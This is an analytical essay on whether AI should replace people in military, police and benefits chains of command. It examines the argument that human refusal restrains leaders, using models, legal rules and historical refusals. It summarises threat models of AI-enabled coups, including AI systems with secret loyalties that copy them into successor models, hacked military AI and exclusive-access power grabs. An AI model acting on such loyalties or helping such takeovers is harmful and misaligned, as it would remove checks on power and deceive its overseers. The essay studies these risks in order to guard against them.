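# Keeping AI out of military, police and civil-service chains of command

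## Chains of command and where a machine can sit in them

A chain of command is the line of people through whom an order passes from the person who gives it to those who carry it out. The phrase comes from armies, but police forces and offices that pay unemployment benefit have chains of command too. A head of government who wants to bomb a bridge, clear a square or stop a payment needs other people to supply information, interpret what the order requires in that case, agree to act on it, and carry it out.

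Software has begun to take over parts of this work. The United States military uses the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that gathers battlefield data and helps staff decide what to attack. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Some governments, lawyers and campaigners want to reserve certain positions in these chains for humans. One reason for doing so, called the refusal argument, is that people who carry out orders restrain their leaders because they may refuse, and that machines in their place would not provide this restraint.

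### From the President to the pilot

On Friday 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered American forces to strike Iran. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later read out the order, which AFP's *'No aborts. Good luck'* (2026) quotes: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth passed it to Central Command, the headquarters responsible for American forces in the Middle East.

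That route follows the statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions, the chain runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise. Caine is the country's top officer, but as chairman he has no command authority and in that chain may only transmit orders from the Secretary to the commanders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains.

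The President made the decision, and Hegseth consented. Hegseth could have questioned the order, delayed it or resigned, but once he agreed he had little to add. The next step required a great deal of interpretation, because the order does not name any buildings. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, and his staff had to turn it into targets, times and weapons. They had done most of this beforehand. Caine spoke of months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. American forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

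Information, such as whether a building stores missiles, travels up the chain of command from analysts to commanders. In the Iran campaign, AI tools first screened incoming data, and human analysts concentrated on higher-level analysis and verification, according to a Central Command spokesman cited in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). Cooper insisted that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, according to the Czech news site Natoaktual.

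The law lets Cooper, as a combatant commander, set the chain of command below him. The chain normally runs through a component for each service, such as U.S. Naval Forces Central Command, to a ship or squadron. More than 100 aircraft, some of them unmanned, took off in the first wave. Their crews carried out the orders and had a last chance to inform their commanders and to withhold consent. How useful that chance is depends on the weapon. A pilot flying low over a road may see a bus on it, but the sailors who launched Tomahawk cruise missiles that day were firing at coordinates.

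A commander can also consent to more than one shot at a time. American air defence crews work under one of three standing permissions, described in an opinion column in The Blaze, *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026). "Weapons hold" allows crews to fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, "weapons tight" only at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. A commander who sets "weapons free" consents in advance to attacks whose details he will learn afterwards.

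### A police order and a benefits decision

A police chain is shorter and looser. Suppose an interior minister wants demonstrators out of a square before a foreign visit. In some countries the law forbids ministers to direct particular operations, so the minister can only ask. The police chief decides whether to consent and interprets what "out of the square" permits, such as a warning, a cordon or tear gas. The commander on the scene interprets the order further, choosing the hour and the streets people may leave by. Information comes from the officers at the front, who can see whether the crowd consists of families or of men with bottles. Those officers also execute the order, and they must interpret it again for each person they face, judging, for example, whether a man is resisting or has fallen. An army can settle much of this weeks ahead in a target list, but a police force mostly cannot,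 so a larger share of the judgement stays with the lowest rank.

In a benefits office, the order takes the form of a rule. Suppose the legislature passes a law that anyone who misses an appointment without good reason loses a month's payment. The minister issues regulations and the department writes guidance on what counts as a good reason, but none of these people will ever hear of the claimant. A caseworker sees the missed appointment in the file, telephones, and learns that the claimant was in hospital with a child (information gathering). She then decides whether a child's illness is a good reason (interpretation) and whether to impose the penalty (consent). If she imposes it, a computer stops the money (execution). Machines have long done this last step, and hardly anyone objects, because a person has already decided on the penalty. When a department automates that decision too, it replaces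 the only person in the chain who had spoken to the claimant.

### Weapons that select targets, and software that recommends them

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this the predominant view and finds variations of it in definitions from the Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The definition is broad enough to include some mundane systems that armed forces have had for decades. These weapons differ from others in that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to a November 2026 explainer from the Turkish outlet Anews. A drone whose pilot picks the target and fires by remote control is not autonomous.

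A *decision-support system* is software that recommends a target or decision for a person to approve or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such system, Israel's Gospel, uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings, tunnels and other structures for attack. A companion system, Lavender, proposes people as targets. It scores individuals on such things as their phone contacts and how often they change address, and flags those with the highest scores. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike.

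In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Michael Horowitz and the analyst Lauren Kahn distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous weapons by the stage at which they are used. Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden. Leaders first decide to start an operation. Commanders and staff then work out what to hit, which is where decision-support systems are used. Finally, operators use weapons, autonomous or not, against those targets. On this view, software used at the middle stage is not a weapon system, even if every target it proposes is struck.

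A second vocabulary describes where the person stands in relation to a "loop", meaning one round of finding a target, deciding on it and attacking it. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), sorted robotic weapons into three kinds by the person's position.

With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine, fits this description. Once a person selects the target, the drone can complete the attack alone, including the final strike, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

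With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The usual example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that finds and hits them automatically, as Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A sailor can switch it off if there is time.

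With the *human out of the loop*, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. Wood and colleagues list the Israeli Harpy among the autonomous weapons already in service. It homes in on enemy radars and destroys them without anyone approving the particular target.

These labels are less firm than they look. Horowitz describes a missile that works much like the Harpy. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker and destroys the radar it finds, with no supervision after launch. The radar might be on the roof of a school. Yet Horowitz classes this missile as semi-autonomous, presumably because the pilot had a target in mind. Human Rights Watch counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous when the supervision is too limited to matter. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, by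 Brian Cox for the Lieber Institute, points out that flipping a switch may also change a weapon's category, using the example of C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, goes further and wants the Pentagon to stop using the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop". His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. The driver is in the loop if the loop means all of driving, but on it if the loop means only the control of speed and distance, even though he does the same things in both cases. The same problem arises with the Air Force's planned "loyal wingman" drones, which will fly beside a piloted fighter and take direction from its pilot. A pilot who gives them a general instruction could be in, on or out of the loop, depending on how it is defined. DiNapoli is right that the terms settle nothing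 by themselves, but they remain useful if one asks each time which action the person can approve or stop, and how long he has to do it.

### Four places for a machine

"AI in the chain of command" can mean a machine that advises, transmits orders, executes them, or commands people. Each role takes something different away from the people in the chain.

When a machine advises, it supplies information and some of the interpretation, and leaves consent to a person. American troops used Maven this way on exercise in Morocco in May 2026. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to fire. Nobody had left the chain of command, but the people in it had far less time to decide. An officer told CBS News, for *AI warfare is here* (2026), that the decision took three minutes, where five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours.

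Transmission gets much less attention. After an operator approves a target from Gospel, the coordinates go on to a suitable weapon. Software that only forwards an order changes little, but staff officers also interpret the orders they pass down, and software can do that too. The Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* describes a "beside-the-loop" arrangement in which a person gives strategic guidance and an AI system interprets it and carries it out. A general would still give the orders, but the colonels and majors who used to ask what he meant would be gone. A machine's place in the chain is even less clear in a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!, the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that the component that spots a target, the one that validates it and the one that attacks may change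 from one engagement to the next.

Machines that execute orders include autonomous weapons and the computer that stops a benefit payment. The public debate over autonomous weapons is mostly about this place in the chain. Human Rights Watch began there in 2012, and a decade of talks in Geneva has concentrated on it. The debate has since widened, and in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) Human Rights Watch expects police forces as well as armies to use such weapons. But a treaty that banned every autonomous weapon could still leave Gospel, Maven and any software that relays or drafts orders in place.

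The last possibility is a machine that commands people. Software already gives instructions to delivery riders and warehouse workers. American law bars a machine from leading a combatant command, since the President may appoint only an officer to the post. But this protects the post more than the officer's role in making decisions, because an officer who signs whatever the planning software drafts commands only in name. The soldiers under him could still refuse an order, but they would do so without the generals who might have declined to pass it on.

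### Three reasons for keeping people in the chain

People who want humans to keep some of these positions give three reasons, often together: humans may refuse orders, a court or a superior can hold them responsible, and a machine should not decide that a person dies. What follows is mainly about refusal. *Losing Humanity* gave it a single sentence, about dictators who could use robots against their own people without fearing that their troops would turn on them. The other two reasons have received more attention, and they support different rules.

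The argument from responsibility concerns whom a court could punish after a wrongful killing, such as an autonomous weapon firing on a wedding. *Losing Humanity* considered the commander who deployed the weapon, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot. It found that holding the first three liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that trying to punish a robot would be pointless, so the law would lose its power to deter and victims would lose their redress. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) repeats the worry and traces it to how opaque and unpredictable these systems are. One reply is that a commander already answers for the permissions he sets, and could answer for a machine he deploys under them. That seems fair where he could foresee what the machine would do, and much less so where he could not. In any case, a state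 can meet the demand for responsibility by naming an officer to answer for each decision, even if that officer has never refused an order and would be no restraint on his superiors.

The argument from dignity holds that there is something wrong in itself with a killing that no human decided on. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 2016) describes life-and-death decisions as a power that only humans had held until then. On this view, a person's death ought to weigh on whoever decides it, and it cannot weigh on a machine. Better accuracy would not answer the objection, because a weapon that made fewer mistakes than any soldier would still be using sensor readings to determine who lives and who dies. Critics point out that the crews who bombed cities in the Second World War did not deliberate about anyone beneath them, and Horowitz argues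 that today's partly autonomous weapons generally make civilian deaths less likely. This will be decisive for people who care chiefly about how many die, but those who think each victim is owed a human decision will reply that area bombing was wrong for the same reason. The argument covers only killing and perhaps other grave violence, so it has little bearing on a stopped payment or an unmanned radar. Within that scope, it would still apply to a robot that reliably refused unlawful orders, if anyone could build one.

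## The argument that people in the chain restrain force

The refusal argument gives no reason to object to such a robot. It does not claim that a killing is worse when a machine decides on it, only that leaders can do less harm when they have to work through people. It has five premises:

1. Using force on a large scale takes the cooperation of many people.
2. Some of those people refuse, and they refuse more often when the order is wrong.
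3. Their refusals, or the expectation of them, hold leaders back.
4. Machines in the same positions would obey whoever controls them.
5. No other safeguard does the same work.

If all five are true, a leader who swaps people for machines sheds a restraint, and nothing takes its place.

The argument requires that people refuse more often when the order is wrong. Officers who refused at random would obstruct the evacuation of a flooded town as often as they obstructed a massacre, and an army would be right to get rid of them. Soldiers can also refuse good orders, such as an order to protect a minority from a mob. The argument can still hold if this sometimes happens, as long as most refusals are of wrong orders.

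The expectation of refusal may matter more than refusal itself. A president who knows that his generals would balk at shelling a city may never propose it. The restraint is then hard to measure, because historians have no refused order to find. If nobody in a country has refused an order for fifty years, its soldiers may be willing to do anything, or its leaders may have learned not to give orders that soldiers would refuse.

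### Atrocity in war, and coups at home

The premises support two conclusions, which often appear together. One is that armies that replaced soldiers with machines would commit more atrocities in war. The other is that rulers with such machines could more easily seize power or crush opposition at home.

In war, a single soldier's refusal can do some good. A gunner who will not fire on a farmhouse spares the family inside, at least until his commander finds another gunner. A ruler who wants to clear his capital can usually get around one soldier's refusal, so restraint at home comes mostly from defection, when whole units or a large share of the security forces refuse and the ruler can no longer use them. Soldiers also tend to know more about what their orders mean at home. A platoon ordered to surround its own parliament will almost certainly realize that something is wrong, while sailors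 launching missiles at coordinates abroad may have no idea.

The two conclusions also call for different rules. Someone who fears atrocities in war will want limits on weapons, while someone who fears a coup will want limits on who commands them and will also worry about unarmed machines, such as software that identifies dissidents or freezes their bank accounts. A person could consistently accept an autonomous missile aimed at an enemy fleet and still want all riot police to be human.

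### Who makes the argument

Human Rights Watch briefly put forward both conclusions in 2012. On war, *Ban Killer Robots Before It's Too Late*, the press release for *Losing Humanity*, warned that autonomous weapons would inherently lack the human qualities that provide "legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians". "Inherently" implies that no design could give a machine these qualities, and later versions of the argument do not go that far. The conclusion about repression comes from the sentence about dictators in *Losing Humanity*, and it rests on what a ruler expects of his troops.

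The longest treatment of the conclusion about coups is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They write that human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "has been a crucial check on power" throughout history. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a working population, which spreads power. AI workers could replace all three, so strikes and civil disobedience after a coup might achieve nothing.

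Davidson and his co-authors expect pressure to make military and government systems follow the law, and do not think machines will obey leaders slavishly by default. But they worry that leaders will push back. In one of their scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because tension with a rival is rising. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots obey him even when that breaks the law. On this account, whether machines would obey depends on who writes their instructions and how carefully.

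They describe three routes to a coup, which they call risk factors. In the first, a leader replaces staff or soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone ("singular loyalties"). In the second, systems that appear to serve an institution secretly obey someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them ("secret loyalties"). An AI system with a secret loyalty could build the same loyalty into the next generation, so the flaw might exist long before an army tests the system it is buying. In the third, a few people have sole use of AI that is far better than everyone else's at designing weapons, hacking and planning ("exclusive access"). They could hack the army's machines and take them over, or build their own force without human workers who might blow the whistle.

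Forethought lists four ways to stage a coup with military AI: a command structure that favours one person, secret loyalties, hacking, and the rapid secret construction of a new force. The first three work only if the state's own armed forces have already deployed such AI. Keeping the army human would therefore block those three, and would help most against the first, but it would do little to stop a private robot army from appearing. Forethought's analysis, published in April 2025, assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, which was far beyond anything that existed at the time.

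Anthropic makes a version of this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude AI models should behave. People who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refuse to take part in something clearly illegitimate, it becomes difficult or impossible. Anthropic fears that AI systems could remove this check by doing these people's work. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have required, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

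The company carefully limits its claim about stopping power grabs to cases where "enough" people refuse and the action is "clearly" illegitimate. It accepts that refusals restrain leaders but draws a different conclusion from Human Rights Watch, and tries to make one product an exception to the rule that machines obey. A reader could agree with the company and still favour a fully automated army, provided that its machines could refuse. Whether anyone can build such machines is a separate question.

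*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary published by the California Law Review, treats the soldier comparison as a case of conscientious objection, a term people usually reserve for those with real moral commitments, such as soldiers, doctors and pharmacists. This reading only partly fits the passage, because an army can excuse a conscientious objector and send someone else. His conscience is clear even though the order is carried out. In the refusal argument, a refusal matters only if it makes the order harder to carry out.

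Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that today's autocracies can be only so repressive, because they need humans to carry out their orders and humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" could let one person or a small group run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In March 2026 he warned that a single leader could in theory control 10 million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026).

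In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei makes a more modest claim, that trained humans are "more likely to object" to illegal orders than a fully automated drone army would be. This is easier to defend because it requires only that soldiers object more often than machines would, not that soldiers be reliable or machines perfectly obedient. He sees a legitimate case for fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries, but none for soldiers or police using them against Americans. He has a stake in where the line is drawn, since his company supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies and has quarrelled with the Pentagon about limits on its use.

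### How much restraint a government loses

Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through five officers in turn, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. All five pass it on 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If four of the officers are replaced with machines that always pass orders on, only one person can stop the order, and it gets through 90% of the time.

The last human makes the most difference. Replacing the first of the five officers with AI raises the chance that an unlawful order gets through from 59% to 66%, while replacing the only one left raises it from 90% to 100%. The example also shows why refusals must fall mainly on unlawful orders. If the same five officers refuse a lawful order only one time in a hundred, lawful orders get through 95% of the time and unlawful ones 59%. If they refuse both kinds equally often, they obstruct lawful orders as much as unlawful ones.

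The argument so far has assumed that a refusal is final, but a leader can often dismiss the officer and appoint another. If he can do this once at each of the five posts, and the replacements are as likely to refuse as the original officers, the unlawful order gets through 95% of the time. Refusals then mostly delay him and make his plan harder to keep secret, which may be enough to ruin a coup attempted overnight.

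The soldiers who carry out an order act side by side rather than in turn, so whether the order fails depends on how many of them refuse. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 soldiers and needs 700 of them to hold his capital. The order fails if more than 300, or 30%, of them refuse. If he replaces 400 of the soldiers with obedient machines, he needs only 300 of the remaining 600 people. Stopping him still takes 301 refusals, but that is now more than half of the remaining soldiers.

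| Machines among the 1,000 | People left | Share of the people who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | More than 30% |
| 200 | 800 | More than 37.5% |
| 400 | 600 | More than 50% |
| 600 | 400 | More than 75% |
| 700 | 300 | Even 100% is not enough |

Once the ruler has 700 machines, he no longer depends on his 300 remaining soldiers. He may not need to automate that large a share of his forces. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter who needs 700 fighters from an army of 100,000 could get them by automating less than 1% of it, if he chose the right units.

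This example assumes that each soldier decides alone. If each of the original 1,000 refuses with probability 0.1, about 100 will refuse, and the chance of more than 300 refusing is practically zero. Mass refusal usually requires people to influence one another. A soldier who refuses by himself may go to prison, but he risks much less if half his company refuses with him.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 soldiers will refuse whatever the others do, another 100 will refuse once they see 50 refusals, and another 200 will refuse once they see 150. The first 50 bring in the 100, those 150 bring in the 200, and the order fails with 350 refusals. If machines replace 400 of the soldiers, with the same proportion taken from every group, only 30 people refuse unprompted. The next group is waiting for 50, so nobody joins them, and the order goes ahead. Even if soldiers respond to the share of their human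 comrades who refuse, rather than the number, refusals stop at 210, which is still too few.

So machines can stop a refusal from spreading even when most of the force is human. They may also change what soldiers expect of one another. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A soldier who knows that 400 machines will join the coup regardless has less reason to expect it to fail, and more reason to join it to be on the winning side.

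A line of officers restrains a leader best when they think independently, whereas a mass of soldiers does so best when they take courage from each other. If the five officers always judge alike, so that either all of them refuse or none does, the order gets through 90% of the time and five officers are no better than one. Five copies of one AI model would likewise be no better than one copy, even if the model sometimes refused.

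### Whether machines would replace soldiers

This argument assumes that machines will replace soldiers. Jon Lindsay disputes this in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), calling it the myth of AI substitution. A new technology can replace some jobs and make others more valuable, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter and jam. The car replaced the horse-drawn carriage but created work for road builders, mechanics and petrol stations, and computers also gave people more to do. Lindsay expects armies that adopt AI to become more complicated, with more procedures and more need for coordination.

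His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. The designers could not know what enemy missiles and decoys would look like or test the system in realistic conditions. Ordinary military software became reliable only because people kept repairing it. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile war would last only 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs.

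If Lindsay is right, an automated army would still include many people, and they could refuse to cooperate. But many of them would not know when to refuse, because a technician who services a drone does not know what orders it will later receive. In a long war, technicians who learned what their drones were doing could ground the fleet by staying at home. That would not stop a coup that lasted one night, because the drones would already be charged.

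The number of people an army employs matters less than how many of them must cooperate in a particular use of force. If one operator can direct ten drones instead of one, an army can keep all its operators, fly ten times as many drones, and need only a tenth as many people to clear a given square. In economic terms the drones have complemented the operators, but the ruler still has fewer people to persuade.

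Lindsay's theory is also less reassuring about repression than about war, because it implies that police officers at home should be easier to replace with machines than infantry abroad. He argues that AI does well in commerce because companies have plenty of data, many chances to practise and settled rules, which are scarce on a battlefield. A government controlling its own capital has far more of all three than an invading army. It has street maps, cameras and identity registers, and its police are out every day.

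Some of the evidence since 2023 supports Lindsay. In the Iran campaign, American forces kept human analysts alongside their AI tools, much as his theory would predict. In the same journal, *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites Lindsay and warns governments against relying too heavily on unmanned weapons to justify cutting troop numbers. But the need for such a warning suggests that some governments are tempted to replace soldiers.

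Other developments weaken Lindsay's argument. Ukraine's Bumblebee drones can already finish an attack by themselves, though Lindsay joked that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away. AI has also improved quickly at cognitive work. Amodei says that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Lindsay could fairly reply that programming is the kind of orderly, data-rich work where he would expect AI to succeed.

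Amodei's more general answer is that AI may work alongside people only for a time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he describes how better ploughs made farmers more productive, and how threshing machines and seed drills then took over parts of the job. Even when machines did 90% of the work, farmers could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Eventually combine harvesters and tractors did nearly all the work, and farm employment collapsed. He expects AI to pass through these stages faster, since developers train each new model to fix the weaknesses of the last. This is a forecast about civilian labour by someone who sells the technology, and war may well be slower to automate. Lindsay's objection is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon have an army without people, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a ruler could automate a few units.

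### Courts, legislatures and elections

A different objection accepts that machines may replace soldiers but denies that soldiers were the restraint that mattered. A prime minister in a settled democracy refrains from arresting the opposition because she would lose in court and then lose her majority and the next election, not because she fears that a sergeant will refuse. Courts and parliament also answer to the public in a way that a sergeant does not, and it seems odd to rest a country's freedom on his private judgement.

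Courts, legislatures and elections restrain a leader because people who could keep obeying him decline to. A court has no troops of its own, so when a judge orders a prisoner's release, a guard has to unlock the cell. If the guard is a machine that answers only to the prime minister, the prisoner stays locked up for as long as the prime minister wants. When a legislature refuses to fund an operation, officials have to stop the payments. An election removes a president because the people who guarded him start taking orders from his successor on the day his term ends.

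The soldiers need the institutions just as much. A lieutenant may not know whether a state of emergency is lawful, and he will know even less about what his comrades think. A supreme court ruling settles the legal question for many soldiers, and all of them learn at once that others have grounds to refuse. In the example of the 1,000 soldiers, such a ruling could raise the number who refuse from the 50 who would do so unprompted to several hundred. If soldiers are willing to refuse but have no court to guide them, the army may decide for itself who governs.

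Institutions might also act earlier, by keeping a leader from acquiring obedient machines. Forethought imagines a scenario in which they fail to do so. A popular president orders AI systems for the whole executive branch that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but judges let the plan proceed under pressure from him. Anthropic lists elections, courts, a free press and institutional oversight among the checks on power, and warns that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power or to account for highly capable AI. Amodei is concerned that governments could circumvent the safeguards that keep democratic armies from turning on their own people, because AI tools need so few people to operate them.

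The premise that no other safeguard can restrain force in the same way is nevertheless too strong. Amodei suggests giving the courts, or a legal review panel, an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. If it worked, a judge could halt an unlawful operation without any soldier's consent, which no judge can do now. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A coup would then still require several people to cooperate, but none of them would have to be soldiers. These are proposals, and a leader who controls the engineers might disable the switch or put the separate systems under one command. But if they can be made to work, they weaken the case for keeping human soldiers in particular, though not the case for ensuring that no leader can act alone.

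Elections and courts would help less against atrocities abroad. Foreign civilians cannot vote out the government that is bombing them, and a court usually learns of an attack after it has happened. The only person able to prevent it may be the one operating the weapon, if he can see what is wrong and is willing to refuse for the sake of strangers.

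## When soldiers have refused orders, and when they have not

Armies punish disobedience, so soldiers who refuse an order take a legal risk whatever their reasons. Most countries make an exception for a manifestly unlawful order, one that an ordinary person would plainly see is illegal. Soldiers have a duty to refuse such an order, and a court can convict them if they obey. The refusal argument depends on soldiers acting on that duty, or at least on their own sense of right and wrong, often enough to restrain leaders.

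### The duty to disobey

International law deals mainly with the soldier who obeyed. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, lets him plead superior orders only if he had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The article, reproduced in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as always manifestly unlawful, so the defence mainly helps people accused of war crimes. Article 33 does not protect a soldier who refuses an order, so he has to hope that his own country's courts will agree with him. Judges have also had little practice with the rule. The Court first dealt with the defence in the Al Hassan case, and gave it three pages of an 822-page judgment, as the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* notes.

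American military law presumes that an order is lawful and, according to Lawfare, has no exact definition of an unlawful one. Under the 2024 Manual for Courts-Martial, reprinted in the Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a soldier disobeys "at the subordinate's peril" unless the order is patently illegal. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless he knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Conscience or religion does not excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order. If a soldier refuses a superior officer's order and a military judge later finds it lawful, he faces up to five years' confinement, or death in time of war. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, subordinates need not screen their orders for doubtful points of law. The Orders Project's *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders*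 advises troops to assume that they must comply at once, and to avoid any statement of refusal unless the order is clearly illegal.

The Law of War Manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, but people can disagree even about this. On 2 September 2025 American forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that they said was carrying drugs, then struck it again and killed two survivors. Many experts on the law of war thought the survivors were shipwrecked, while the administration defended the second strike as lawful. In November 2025 six Democratic legislators, all veterans or former intelligence officers, released a video reminding troops to refuse illegal orders (The Nation, 2026), but this reminder helps only soldiers who can tell which orders are illegal.

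The best-known test came in Israel on 29 October 1956, when the government imposed a curfew on Arab villages at the start of the Sinai campaign while many villagers were still in their fields. Half an hour later, Israeli forces at Kafr Qasim shot dead 49 people, including women and children, who were on their way home and had not heard of the curfew, according to Al-Monitor (2016). Units at other villages had the same orders, but most of their commanders let latecomers through. *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013) explains that the trial that followed established the doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order in Israeli military law. The court wrote that the illegality of such an order should "fly like a black flag above the order given", so illegality that only a lawyer could detect is not enough. The court convicted eight men, all of whom were free by 1960.

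An order to shoot families coming home from work meets this test easily, but an order for an airstrike may not. In May 2023 Israel killed three Islamic Jihad commanders in their homes at night, along with ten civilians. Eli Bachar, formerly chief legal adviser to the security service Shin Bet, argued that the order was manifestly unlawful because commanders knew that about ten innocent people would die. Ran Goren, a former deputy commander of the air force, had written a few days earlier that pilots cannot know all the considerations behind a strike and should rely on the lawyers who cleared it. Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* sets out both views and concludes that nobody involved feels responsible for the whole strike, because the intelligence officer only supplies information, the lawyer only approves the plan and the pilot only fires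 the missile. Legal review may stop some unlawful orders, but a pilot who trusts it is less likely to refuse the ones it misses.

German law gives soldiers the most room to refuse orders. Section 11 of the Soldiers' Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten* (1956)) forbids a soldier to follow an order if doing so would be a crime, although he is guilty only if he recognises the crime or it is obvious from what he knows. He may also disregard an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court went further and acquitted an army major whom a lower court had demoted to captain. He had refused to help develop military software because it might be of use in the Iraq war. The court accepted a defence of conscience that an American officer would not have had. According to Schultz's *Was the War on Iraq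 Illegal?*, the judges asked whether his decision was serious and binding on him, not whether it was correct.

Legal protection for refusing orders does not by itself lead soldiers to refuse. East Germany's *Strafgesetzbuch* (1977) exempted soldiers from punishment for refusing an order that would break international or criminal law, but border guards still shot people at the Berlin Wall as late as 1989.

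### Leipzig and Moscow

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, had told officials to prevent such protests, and several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready, though some militiamen had stayed at home. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief for the district, telephoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, Honecker's deputy, promised to ring back. While they waited, Hackenberg and the district police chief told their men to act only in self-defence. The march was almost over by the time Krenz rang, and Honecker lost power nine days later.

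Mary Elise Sarotte's *The Collapse* (2014) reconstructs the evening of 9 October 1989 in Leipzig. Historians have found no written order to fire on the crowd, so strictly speaking nobody refused one. But delay and absence are also forms of refusal, and both occurred that evening. The local leaders may also have feared that their men would not shoot.

In Moscow the refusal was more direct. On 18 August 1991 Soviet hardliners confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning announced that they had taken over. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with tens of thousands of supporters outside. The KGB planned to storm it on the night of 20 August with Alpha, its special forces unit, and support from paratroopers. Alpha's officers looked at the crowd, concluded that they could take the building only by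 killing a great many people, and refused. The paratroopers held back too. The defence minister withdrew his forces the next day and the coup collapsed.

Seven months earlier, Alpha had helped to storm the television tower in Vilnius, where Soviet forces killed 14 civilians. Gorbachev then denied giving the order, so Alpha's officers had good reason to expect that politicians would blame them for a second massacre. Accounts differ on who refused first, and every officer involved had a motive to claim the credit once the coup had failed. But the plotters clearly had very few units able to carry out the assault, so the refusal of a few hundred men mattered more than the obedience of the thousands of soldiers already on the streets.

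### My Lai and a false alarm

Hugh Thompson and Stanislav Petrov often appear in arguments for keeping people in the chain of command, though neither man refused an order to attack.

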